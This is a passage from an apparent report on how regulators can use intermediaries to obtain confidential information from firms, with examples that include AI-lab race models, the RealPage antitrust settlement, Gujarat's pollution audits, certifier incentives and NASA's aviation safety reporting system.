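| Return from a public warning | Pursuit, public warnings only | Change in accident probability | Pursuit, with a confidential channel | Change in accident probability |
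|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 11.4% | −0.0202 | 8.3% | −0.0239 |
| 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 | 8.3% | −0.0958 |
| 4 | 60.6% | −0.0244 | 8.3% | −0.1593 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.0767 | 8.3% | −0.2843 |

With the confidential channel, larger rewards no longer backfire, as long as the regulator pays the same for both kinds of report, which keeps the difference between them at 0.25. If the regulator added a bonus of 1 for public warnings, the difference would rise to 1.25 and the rival would speed up after 42 per cent of those warnings.

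Most laboratories with findings still do not report them. With both channels open and a return of 4, 31.25 per cent of advanced laboratories with findings report, as do 32.64 per cent of the others with findings. Even without a rival, only a third would report, because for the rest a report costs more to prepare than it is worth. The channel therefore removes nearly all the non-reporting caused by competition, but not that caused by the cost of preparing a report. Compulsory confidential reports would lower the probability of an accident by 0.4 points, provided the laboratories did not respond by testing less.

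(The same figures also allow an equilibrium in which nobody warns publicly, because the rival would take any public warning as a sign of an advanced laboratory. Every report is then confidential, and the probability of an accident falls by 0.125 points.)

### If the confidential report leaks

Much depends on Ding's assumption that the rival never finds out about a confidential report. When both channels are in use, only advanced laboratories choose the confidential one, so a rival that learned of a leaked report would know for certain that the laboratory was advanced, and would speed up every time. An advanced laboratory would be far better off issuing a public warning than having a confidential report leak.

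If one confidential report in ten leaks, confidentiality is less attractive to advanced laboratories, and they will use the confidential channel only if pursuit after a public warning rises to 18.33 per cent. Accident probability then falls by about 0.127 points instead of 0.159, which is still a much larger fall than without the channel. Advanced laboratories would stop using the channel if more than about 52 per cent of reports leaked.

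Competitors can learn about a report without seeing it, by watching how others respond. If a dozen software companies release urgent patches in the same week, a rival may guess that someone has reported a vulnerability. The intermediary can make this harder to guess by sending findings to defenders at fixed intervals or mixing them with findings from other sources, but any delay leaves the software exposed for longer.

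Ding's results also hold only if the rival can catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to close, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

### Competing firms that report to the same mediator

Dai and Merotto study price-setting firms that, unlike Ding's laboratory, cannot prove what they know. The firms sell similar products, and each gains customers when its rivals charge more. The mediator's purpose is to advise these competitors by recommending a price to each in confidence, whereas Ding's laboratory's rival learns about the findings only as a side effect. Dai and Merotto ask when such a mediator can lead firms to set prices different from those they would set without it.

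The mediator can achieve nothing if each firm's secret is its cost of production, whatever the distribution of costs, but it can sometimes make a difference if the secret is the strength of demand for the firm's product.

Suppose a low-cost firm makes each unit for 2 and sells it for 10, a margin of 8, while a high-cost firm makes each unit for 6 and sells it for 12, a margin of 6. If the mediator uses the firms' reports at all, a firm that reports high costs must on average face higher prices from its rivals, because they can charge more when they expect it to charge more. If reporting high costs instead of low ones gains a firm n extra customers in this way, those customers are worth 8n to a low-cost firm but only 6n to a high-cost firm.

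To stop low-cost firms from lying, the mediator has to offer something in return for a report of low costs. What it can offer is better information about the rivals' prices. Let this be worth R, which in the model is the same for both types of firm. Honesty then requires

R ≥ 8n for low-cost firms, and R ≤ 6n for high-cost firms.

Both conditions can hold only if n is zero, in which case the rivals' prices do not depend on the report and the mediator makes no difference. Dai and Merotto show that payments linked to the reports would not help either because, like R, they would be worth the same to both types.

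Now suppose that both firms have costs of 4 and differ in demand. The firm with weak demand sells at 10 and the firm with strong demand at 12, so their margins are 6 and 8. A report of strong demand leads rivals to charge more, which is now worth most to the firms that really do have strong demand. Honesty requires

R ≥ 6n for firms with weak demand, and R ≤ 8n for firms with strong demand,

and any R between 6n and 8n will do.

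The mediator can run such a scheme by asking each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If all the firms answer "below", the mediator sometimes announces this. A firm that reports weak demand therefore learns something about its rivals, and a firm that reports strong demand benefits from its rivals' higher prices.

The mediator can't always make the information valuable enough. In Dai and Merotto's model with n firms, demand for a firm's product is D + θ, less half its own price, plus r times the sum of its rivals' prices. The firm's private demand level θ has an average of μ and a minimum of θ_L, and every firm has unit cost C. As long as prices do not fall below cost, the scheme works if and only if

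μ − θ_L > [2D + (2r(n − 1) − 1)C + 2μ] / [3 − 2r(n − 1)].

With two firms, D = 0, r = 0.25, C = 8 and μ = 10, the right side is 6.4, so the weakest possible demand must be below 3.6. If the firms made public announcements instead, no figure would be low enough, because every firm would claim strong demand and nobody would believe it.

### Applying the result to a regulator

A firm's unit cost depends largely on its technology, while demand depends on what customers want. Dai and Merotto's result therefore suggests that secrets about technology are harder for competitors to share than secrets about customers, even through a mediator.

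The rule has exceptions. If a firm's secret is the quality of its product, which raises both its costs and what customers will pay, a mediator may be able to help when the effect on customers is large enough. Dai and Merotto also describe two firms whose research costs are private, where each firm's research lowers both firms' production costs. A mediator can sometimes help these firms coordinate their research, even though the secret is clearly technological. The kind of competition matters too. Dai and Merotto cite a 2014 paper by Maria Goltsman and Gregory Pavlov, which shows that a mediator can, under some conditions, help two firms share information about their private costs when they choose quantities instead of prices.

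A bigdifficulty in applying the result is that the model has no regulator. If an intermediary sends a cost summary to an agency, and the firm's rivals neither see it nor are affected by it, the summary doesn't change their prices. In the example, n is then zero, and the firm loses this reason to lie. It may still lie because it fears a lower price cap, but that is the ratchet effect, which doesn't involve competitors. The competitive reason to lie returns if the agency publishes average costs or uses the firms' reports to set one price cap for the whole industry.

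Dai and Merotto's mediator also cannot check reports and has no information of its own, unlike an intermediary that audits the firms' accounts. The result is therefore a reason to distrust an industry body that collects unaudited costs and sends advice back to its members, but it has little bearing on an auditor that reports only to the regulator.

Getting firms to agree early can also help. In some cases where quality is private, firms would gain by agreeing to share their information before they learn it, but would lie about it afterwards. If an intermediary arranges access to a firm's test records before the tests take place, it does not have to rely on the firm to report the results honestly. When only costs are private, sharing would lower the firms' joint profits, so they have no reason to agree even in advance, and a regulator would have to make sharing compulsory.

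### When the intermediary helps firms to collude

An intermediary that sends information back to competitors can also help them too much. In Dai and Merotto's model, no type of firm loses from a mediator's scheme, and whenever a scheme can change prices, some scheme makes every type better off. The model leaves out the effect on customers.

RealPage, a Texas company that sells software for setting rents, is the best-known recent example of the danger. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of its products took confidential data from landlords, including rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department also alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed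 pricing strategies at meetings RealPage held for them.

It is hard to get competitors to report honestly, but that gave renters little protection here. RealPage's two products pulled their data from the software in which landlords recorded leases and rent payments, so they did not depend on landlords' claims about their buildings. Direct access to accurate records can make an intermediary as useful to a cartel as to a regulator.

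On 24 November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement whose terms show what it thought was necessary to make shared data less dangerous.

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use a competitor's confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data may not do so for any area smaller than the country.
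- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The 12-month age limit is much stricter than earlier practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, American agencies used to offer a "safe harbor" for exchanges of sufficiently old and aggregated data that a third party had anonymised. Three months was the usual benchmark for age. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, so an intermediary can no longer rely on it. But 12 months is not a general standard either, because the Justice Department says that the right limits depend on the industry.

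*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement. The settlement does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV confirmed at the time that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage has since argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot. *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (Law360) reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

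Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported on 3 November that the court had approved the settlements. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* explains that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders, but the renters' settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents. A judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for the District's own jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

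The main risk for a regulator's intermediary is in the information it gives back to firms. Participants often ask for something in return for their data, such as a comparison with the industry average. A recent local average can help them predict one another's prices, and if it covers only a few firms, it may also reveal individual figures. An annual report on last year's safety incidents is much less risky.

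Firms can also collude over technology. In the car emissions example, a manufacturer had reason to demonstrate its technology only if its rival lacked it. If an intermediary told two manufacturers that they both had the technology, neither would have reason to demonstrate it, and the regulator would lose its best chance of learning that they have it.

### When public knowledge makes a race safer

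Withholding information from competitors has its own drawback, because a competitor that does not know where it stands may assume it is behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state has a given capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

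Making capabilities public can make states more or less careful, depending on how close they are. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard has little to gain by taking less care. If they learn that they are close, both take less care in order to get ahead.

The balance depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the extreme case, the state with the better performance always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader then deploys safely with probability

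min(1, Δ/η),

where Δ is the gap in capability and η, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 or more leads to no risk at all. A gap of 0.45 leads to a disaster half the time, and a gap of 0.09 leads to one nine times in ten.

When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state takes large risks because it expects to be behind, while a strong one is more careful even if its rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public and private knowledge are equally dangerous when decisiveness is 6. At that level, a state with a capability lead of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.44, has a 65 per cent chance of winning.

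Four cases from the Cold War and after illustrate the model. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. Here secrecy about a large gap made the race more dangerous. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, made a small gap public and set off the space race. South Africa's secret nuclear programme prompted no race with its rivals, and most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up. These cases fit the model, but four examples chosen to illustrate it cannot show that information was the main cause. The missile case is as much about unverified claims as about secrecy, since an inspection would have shown that the Soviet figures were false.

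In both models, news of a small or contestable lead is dangerous. In Ding's, a rival speeds up when it learns that the laboratory is advanced, which seems to favour secrecy, but a laboratory counts as advanced only if a rival could still catch up. The models differ in who is racing. States at odds over a weapon may care more about losing than firms do, and firms can sometimes share a market.

An intermediary that measures several developers might therefore want to publish wide gaps and keep narrow ones secret. If it always did so, everyone would infer a narrow gap whenever it published nothing, as in unravelling. To prevent this, it would have to either withhold some wide gaps too, which would leave those races more dangerous than necessary, or decide before measuring whether to publish every gap or none.

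That decision may need to change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a period of low decisiveness, because nobody knew how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the path to a bomb, and a small lead mattered more. On this account, it is safest for an intermediary to publish comparisons between developers while nobody yet knows what it will take to win.

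## Keep the intermediary neutral and discreet

The models so far assume the intermediary follows its published rule. A real intermediary may sell favourable reports, design its tests to raise its own revenue, abandon the rule once it has seen the data, or lose control of its files.

### When the plant pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

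Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported, even though the safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

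The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
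2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

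The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its audits were. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

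The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings under the old system increase the estimated effect. Capping the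 top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant, though the researchers think the extreme readings are genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The changes also depend on one another. A fixed fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks its work. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

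*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that publicised the experiment, says it is reasonable to expect similar results in other sectors. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious. Gujarat's regulator was willing to act on bad reports, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would be less useful to an agency that rarely punishes anyone. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on plants or a public budget.

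### The price of an honest reputation

A certifier paid by the firms it certifies may stay honest to protect its reputation. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when reputation is enough to keep it honest. In the model, a new firm arrives each period with a product whose quality is known only to the firm and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The certifier can sell the firm an honest score for a fee p, or a false perfect score for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality after they buy, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied.

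If the certifier is honest, firms with a quality above 2p buy a score, and buyers value the rest at their average, p. A false perfect score would raise a poor firm's price from p to 1, so the firm would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier refuses if

λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c)/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of the certifier's future honest business. The next firm buys a score with probability 1 − 2p, each score earns p minus the testing cost c, and δ is the weight the certifier gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. On the left, λ is the fraction of the bribe that the certifier can enjoy. It is below 1 if the firm has to pay indirectly, such as through a consulting contract.

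Suppose that testing costs nothing and λ is 1. An honest certifier earns the most at a fee of 0.25, where δ has to be at least 0.857. At a fee of 0.1, δ has to be at least 0.918 because the certifier has less to lose. Strausz also finds that the fee that best protects honesty is higher than the most profitable one. A higher fee keeps more decent firms out, which makes an uncertified product worth more and a false score worth less. In this example, the best fee for honesty is 0.293, which lowers the required δ only slightly, to 0.854.

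Competition has a larger effect. If two certifiers charge 0.25 and split the customers, each has half as much future business to protect, so δ has to be at least 0.923. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly.

The calculation assumes that buyers detect every false score. If they detected only a quarter of them, even a single certifier would need a δ of 0.96. Reputation is therefore weak protection when the secret is a capability that may stay hidden for years.

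Vaguer certificates make bribery less attractive. Suppose the certifier only issues a "pass" to firms with a quality of at least 0.5. Buyers value a product at 0.75 with a pass and 0.25 without, so a failing firm would pay at most 0.5 for a false pass, compared with 0.75 for a false perfect score. With the same fee of 0.25, the certifier earns as much as before and needs a δ of only 0.8. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find the same effect when the certifier adds random error to its results. A patient certifier can stay honest while revealing everything, but a less patient one can stay honest only if its certificates are noisy. They warn that banning imprecise ratings could destroy a market in which certifiers earn little from their reputations.

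Another option is a certifier that cares about more than money. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* (Mahenc, 2015) studies a certifier of environmental quality that values both revenue and social welfare, and finds that it can be honest only if it gives more weight to welfare.

### Certifiers that profit from saying little

An honest certifier may still tell the regulator almost nothing if that is more profitable. In Lizzeri's classic *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard and still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

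To see how, suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each firm knows its own. The certifier charges 0.5 and announces only that a firm has taken its test. If every firm takes it, buyers value a tested product at the average, 0.5. They value an uncertified product at 0 because they assume the firm has something to hide. Even the worst firm is then willing to pay the fee. The certifier collects everything the firms earn, and buyers learn nothing. This certifier uses coarse grades to collect more fees, whereas Harbaugh and Rasmusen's used them to attract firms that would otherwise have stayed away.

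A profit-seeking certifier may also leave some firms untested. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) find that such a certifier earns the most when only a fraction of sellers learn their quality. A firm with bad news can then pass for one with no news, as Dye described.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a different trap that firms can fall into when they don't know their own quality. Suppose a product is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and neither the firm nor the buyers know which. Without a certifier, the firm sells it for 0.5. Now a certifier offers a free, accurate test and charges slightly less than 0.5 to disclose the result. Buyers can't see whether the firm has taken the test.

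The firm would like to ignore the offer and keep selling at 0.5. But if buyers expected that, it could take the free test and either disclose a good result and earn a little more than 0.5, or withhold a bad one and still earn 0.5. So it takes the test. Buyers know this, so they value a product without a disclosed result at 0. Half of all firms pay the fee, and the firm's expected earnings fall from 0.5 to about 0.25. The test has created no value, because the firm would have sold the product anyway.

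A noisy test earns the certifier more. Suppose a good product gets a score of 1 two-thirds of the time and a middle score otherwise, while a bad product gets the middle score one-ninth of the time and 0 otherwise. A product with a middle score is worth 0.75 on average. Firms with a score of 1 still disclose, which lowers the value of an undisclosed product to at most 0.25, so firms with a middle score disclose too. Five in nine firms now pay the fee instead of half, which raises the certifier's revenue from 0.25 to about 0.28. Haghpanah and colleagues show that the test with the highest guaranteed revenue has a continuous range of scores, and that the certifier always charges for disclosure. They conclude that the existence of a large, profitable certification industry does not prove that its information helps anyone.

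The trap works only because a firm cannot prove that it has not taken the test. A public register of tested firms would provide that proof, but it could also discourage testing that the regulator wants.

Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas Strausz finds that it makes bribery harder to resist. The results are compatible because certifiers in Lizzeri's model cannot lie. A regulator should welcome competition if it can check the certifiers itself, but be wary of it if it relies on their reputations. Gujarat's new system had many auditors, but they did not compete on price or leniency.

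### Good intentions without commitment

An intermediary that wants nothing for itself can still fail, because good intentions may stop it from following its rule. In Myerson's trading example, the mediator kept both sides honest by refusing some trades that it knew would benefit them. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) considers an intermediary that cannot refuse such trades, because it wants to maximise the gains from trade and so approves any trade it believes to be worthwhile.

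Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the intermediary asked for exact values, it would approve every trade in which the buyer's was higher, and both sides would misstate their values to get a better price. It does better by asking each side only whether its value is above or below 0.5. If the buyer answers "above" and the seller "below", they trade at 0.5. If both give the same answer, the intermediary knows only that their values are equal on average, so it expects no gain from a trade and is willing to keep its promise to refuse it.

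The drawback is that the intermediary achieves only the same outcome as a posted price of 0.5 that each side can accept or reject. Eilat and Pauzner prove that no such intermediary can do better when values are uniformly distributed. The average gain is 0.125, compared with 0.141 for an intermediary that could commit to refusing trades in which the buyer's value was less than 0.25 above the seller's. With other distributions, an intermediary without commitment may do better than a posted price, but it always falls short of one with commitment.

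The lottery persuades firms to admit to a dangerous capability, but a public-spirited intermediary would have the same difficulty running it, because it would want to refuse every firm that confessed. The regulator should therefore have a machine run the lottery, or someone with no preference about the outcome.

### Leaks and court orders

A firm with a very valuable secret may reject an arrangement that other firms consider safe, because it would lose more from a leak. In the boiler example, the burner design was worth as much to the plant as 40 licensed hours. If the intermediary's files leak with probability ℓ, a plant with a 40-hour boiler expects 40 − 40ℓ from reporting, compared with 25 if it stays silent along with the 10-hour plants. It will report if the risk is below 37.5 per cent. If the design were worth 400 hours, it would report only if the risk were below 3.75 per cent.

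Legal disclosure is harder to prevent than theft. A confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it, so a court can still order the intermediary to produce its files, and public-records law may require an agency to release any copies the intermediary has given it. The AI vendors who assumed that rivals could obtain anything they wrote to a government were worried about this kind of disclosure. Before requesting any reports, the intermediary should find out which laws could force it to disclose them, and tell the firms.

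Only legislation can fully protect the files, but the intermediary can limit the damage by collecting less and by deleting reports on a schedule fixed in advance. But once the reports are deleted, nobody can check that the intermediary followed its rule, and the regulator will find it harder to prove that a firm lied. One compromise is to keep the reports until an auditor has checked a random sample of them against the summaries.

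### Inspecting at random to protect informants

Some of the best information about a firm comes from its employees, who may fear retaliation if they report it. Keeping their names secret is not enough if the firm can work out from the regulator's actions that someone has talked. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that the regulator then has to respond less strongly to complaints and sometimes act without one.

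Suppose an engineer knows that a plant is hiding a fault. The plant gains 3.75 from hiding it and would lose 10 from an inspection. An inspection is worth 3 to the engineer if they reported the fault, and nothing if they stayed silent. The plant can't see whether the engineer has complained, but it can see an inspection and can threaten to punish the engineer if one takes place. The plant loses one unit for each unit of harm it inflicts.

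- If the regulator inspects only after a complaint, the plant threatens a punishment of more than 3. The engineer says nothing, no inspector comes, and the plant never has to carry out its threat. It keeps the whole 3.75.
- If the regulator inspects after every complaint and also inspects a quarter of the plants without complaints, the plant has to threaten a punishment of 4 to keep the engineer quiet. It must now carry out that threat a quarter of the time. Hiding the fault costs it 0.25 × (10 + 4) = 3.5 on average, which is still less than 3.75.
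- If the regulator inspects after only half of complaints, and still inspects a quarter of the other plants, a complaint changes the chance of an inspection by less. The plant now has to threaten a punishment of 6, and hiding the fault costs it 0.25 × (10 + 6) = 4. Leaving the engineer free to complain would cost it 5. It does better to fix the fault.

The regulator has made the plant honest by ignoring half the complaints, but as a result inspectors visit many plants that have done nothing wrong.

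A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite eBay, where fear of retaliatory reviews helped keep 99.1 per cent of feedback positive. They advise starting with enough inspections of plants without complaints that informants are willing to speak up. The regulator can then raise the inspection rates for plants with and without complaints, keeping the ratio between the two constant. Informants' willingness to report depends on that ratio, so changes in the number of complaints then reflect changes in the plants' behaviour. An intermediary that receives the complaints can run this scheme if it also chooses some plants without complaints for inspection.

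### Conflicts of interest on an expert panel

An intermediary may rely on a panel of experts, some of whom have ties to the industry. Usually it either names those experts or keeps their ties secret. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, propose publishing only how many experts lean each way. The experts still sign their reports, and the intermediary releases the count only after every expert has filed.

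Suppose seven members of a panel of ten have ties that favour calling a chemical safe, but only five members call it safe. An outsider can tell from the count alone that at least two members went against their own interests. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for the same reports, the outsider learns as much about the chemical from the count as from the full list of names. The names add nothing because the outsider, given the reports and the count, could fill them in at random without knowing anything about the chemical.

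The count gives experts a better incentive to be honest. In the model, experts care about their reputation for ability, and the truth eventually comes out. If the public knows an expert has industry ties, it blames a wrong "safe" verdict on those ties and lowers its opinion of the expert's ability only slightly. Secrecy and the count both remove this excuse, but the count also lets the public notice when the panel as a whole goes against its members' interests. When the panel is large and almost no experts go against their interests, the reputational gain from starting to do so is in the ratio 1:4:5 under naming, secrecy and the count.

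That ratio describes only the first steps away from a panel in which everyone follows their interests. Lukyanov and Salakhov show that the count can produce informative reports where naming and secrecy produce none, but the range of conditions is narrow, and it disappears if the experts' private evidence is right more than about 72 per cent of the time. Even within that range, the panel may settle into reporting nothing useful. The count also hides nothing if all the members lean the same way or if anyone can look up who funds them. For a large panel with a mixture of private ties, the count is still an easy improvement, since the intermediary only has to collect declarations and wait until the reports are in.

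### What computation can replace

If people are the weak point, a designer may want to replace them with a machine. Three technologies could take over parts of the intermediary's job.

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to anyone. Suppose three plants discharge 20, 30 and 70 tonnes, and the regulator wants only the total. Each plant splits its figure into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of two computers run by different operators.

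| Plant | True figure | Sent to first computer | Sent to second computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 83 | −63 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 70 | −45 | 115 |
| Total | 120 | 50 | 70 |

Each computer publishes its own total, and the two add up to 120. Neither operator can work out any plant's figure from the numbers it holds. Real systems draw the numbers so that each one alone reveals nothing. More elaborate versions can apply almost any rule, including one with a lottery. The method replaces the person who holds the files, as long as the operators do not pool their numbers. Someone must still decide what is safe to publish, because a total for three plants reveals as much about each of them as it did when a person added it up.

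*Protected hardware* keeps all the data in one place, inside a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot read. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how such a chip can prove to outsiders exactly which program it is running. A firm can then check the intermediary's rule before sending its report, and nobody can change the rule afterwards. This provides the commitment that Eilat and Pauzner's intermediary lacked.

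The chip can also run a program that deletes what it has read. Schlegel and Sun suggest that an AI model inside it could evaluate a trade secret, output a verdict and delete the rest. A court cannot order anyone to hand over data that no longer exist. But the firm still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by observing how long their operations take and how they use memory.

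*Conditional disclosure devices* would remove the need for an intermediary. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a setting in which each party hands its decisions to a program that can examine the other parties' programs before revealing anything. In the paper's example, a country could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country's program would admit them only if the rival's program was bound not to attack that point. Similarly, a plant could open its whole file to a regulator whose program was bound not to use the cost figures to lower the price.

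DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can achieve any feasible outcome that gives every type of every party at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These outcomes need not be incentive compatible, so they include efficient ones that a mediator relying on unverifiable claims could not reach. They say current systems lack the necessary abilities. A regulator would also have to bind itself to a program's decision, and the ratchet effect arises when it cannot make that kind of commitment.

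| Technology | What it replaces | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | The person who holds the files and applies the rule | The operators not to pool their data |
| Protected hardware | The intermediary's promises to follow the rule, keep the data secret and delete them | The chip's maker and its defences |
| Conditional disclosure devices | The intermediary, and the regulator's promise about how it will use the information | The programs to bind their owners, and the disclosures to be true |

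None of the three technologies ensures that a firm's report is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a party cannot disclose anything false. The other two technologies process whatever the firm enters, so the river plant would claim high costs to a sealed chip as readily as to a person. If Gujarat's auditors had sent their invented readings through a secure system, it would have kept the readings confidential and applied the rule correctly, but still wrongly reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit.

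A meter that encrypts its own readings would stop auditors from making them up, but plants could still reduce their pollution just for the audit. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the day. The colleges dealt with that problem by visiting unannounced, which required people.

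## Judge an arrangement by how it works in practice

The models suggest six questions to ask about any real arrangement.

1. Who sees the raw data? A firm will hold back from anyone who might pass its file to rivals, the public or the office that sets its prices.
2. What may the summary contain? It has to be vague enough that no firm would rather lie, but precise enough to change a decision.
3. What can the firm hide? It may be able to conceal a bad result, perform badly on purpose in a test, or avoid measuring a risk at all.
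4. Who pays the intermediary, and who chooses it? An auditor that the firm can replace has a reason to please the firm.
5. What happens after bad news? If every admission leads to the full penalty, only firms that expect to be caught will admit anything.
6. Who can change the rule later? A promise of confidentiality or leniency is worth little if next year's officials can withdraw it.

### Why pilots report to NASA

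In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a report to the FAA could amount to a confession. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself, and proposed NASA, which researches aviation but has no power over pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*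 quotes the FAA's explanation that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator at the time, also insisted on strong protection from penalties for pilots who reported. Because this protection was introduced together with the switch to NASA as the recipient of reports, we can't tell from the history which of the two changes persuaded pilots to report.

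NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report.

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
2. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify the details.
3. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a time stamp, and deletes its own record of those details.
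4. Reports that analysts have examined in detail go into a public database without identifying information. NASA destroys the originals.

When an intermediary deletes its files, nobody can later prove what a firm told it. The returned strip solves part of this problem by letting the reporter prove that they filed a report, while leaving NASA with nothing for a court to demand. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

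Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA does not use their reports against them. And if it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
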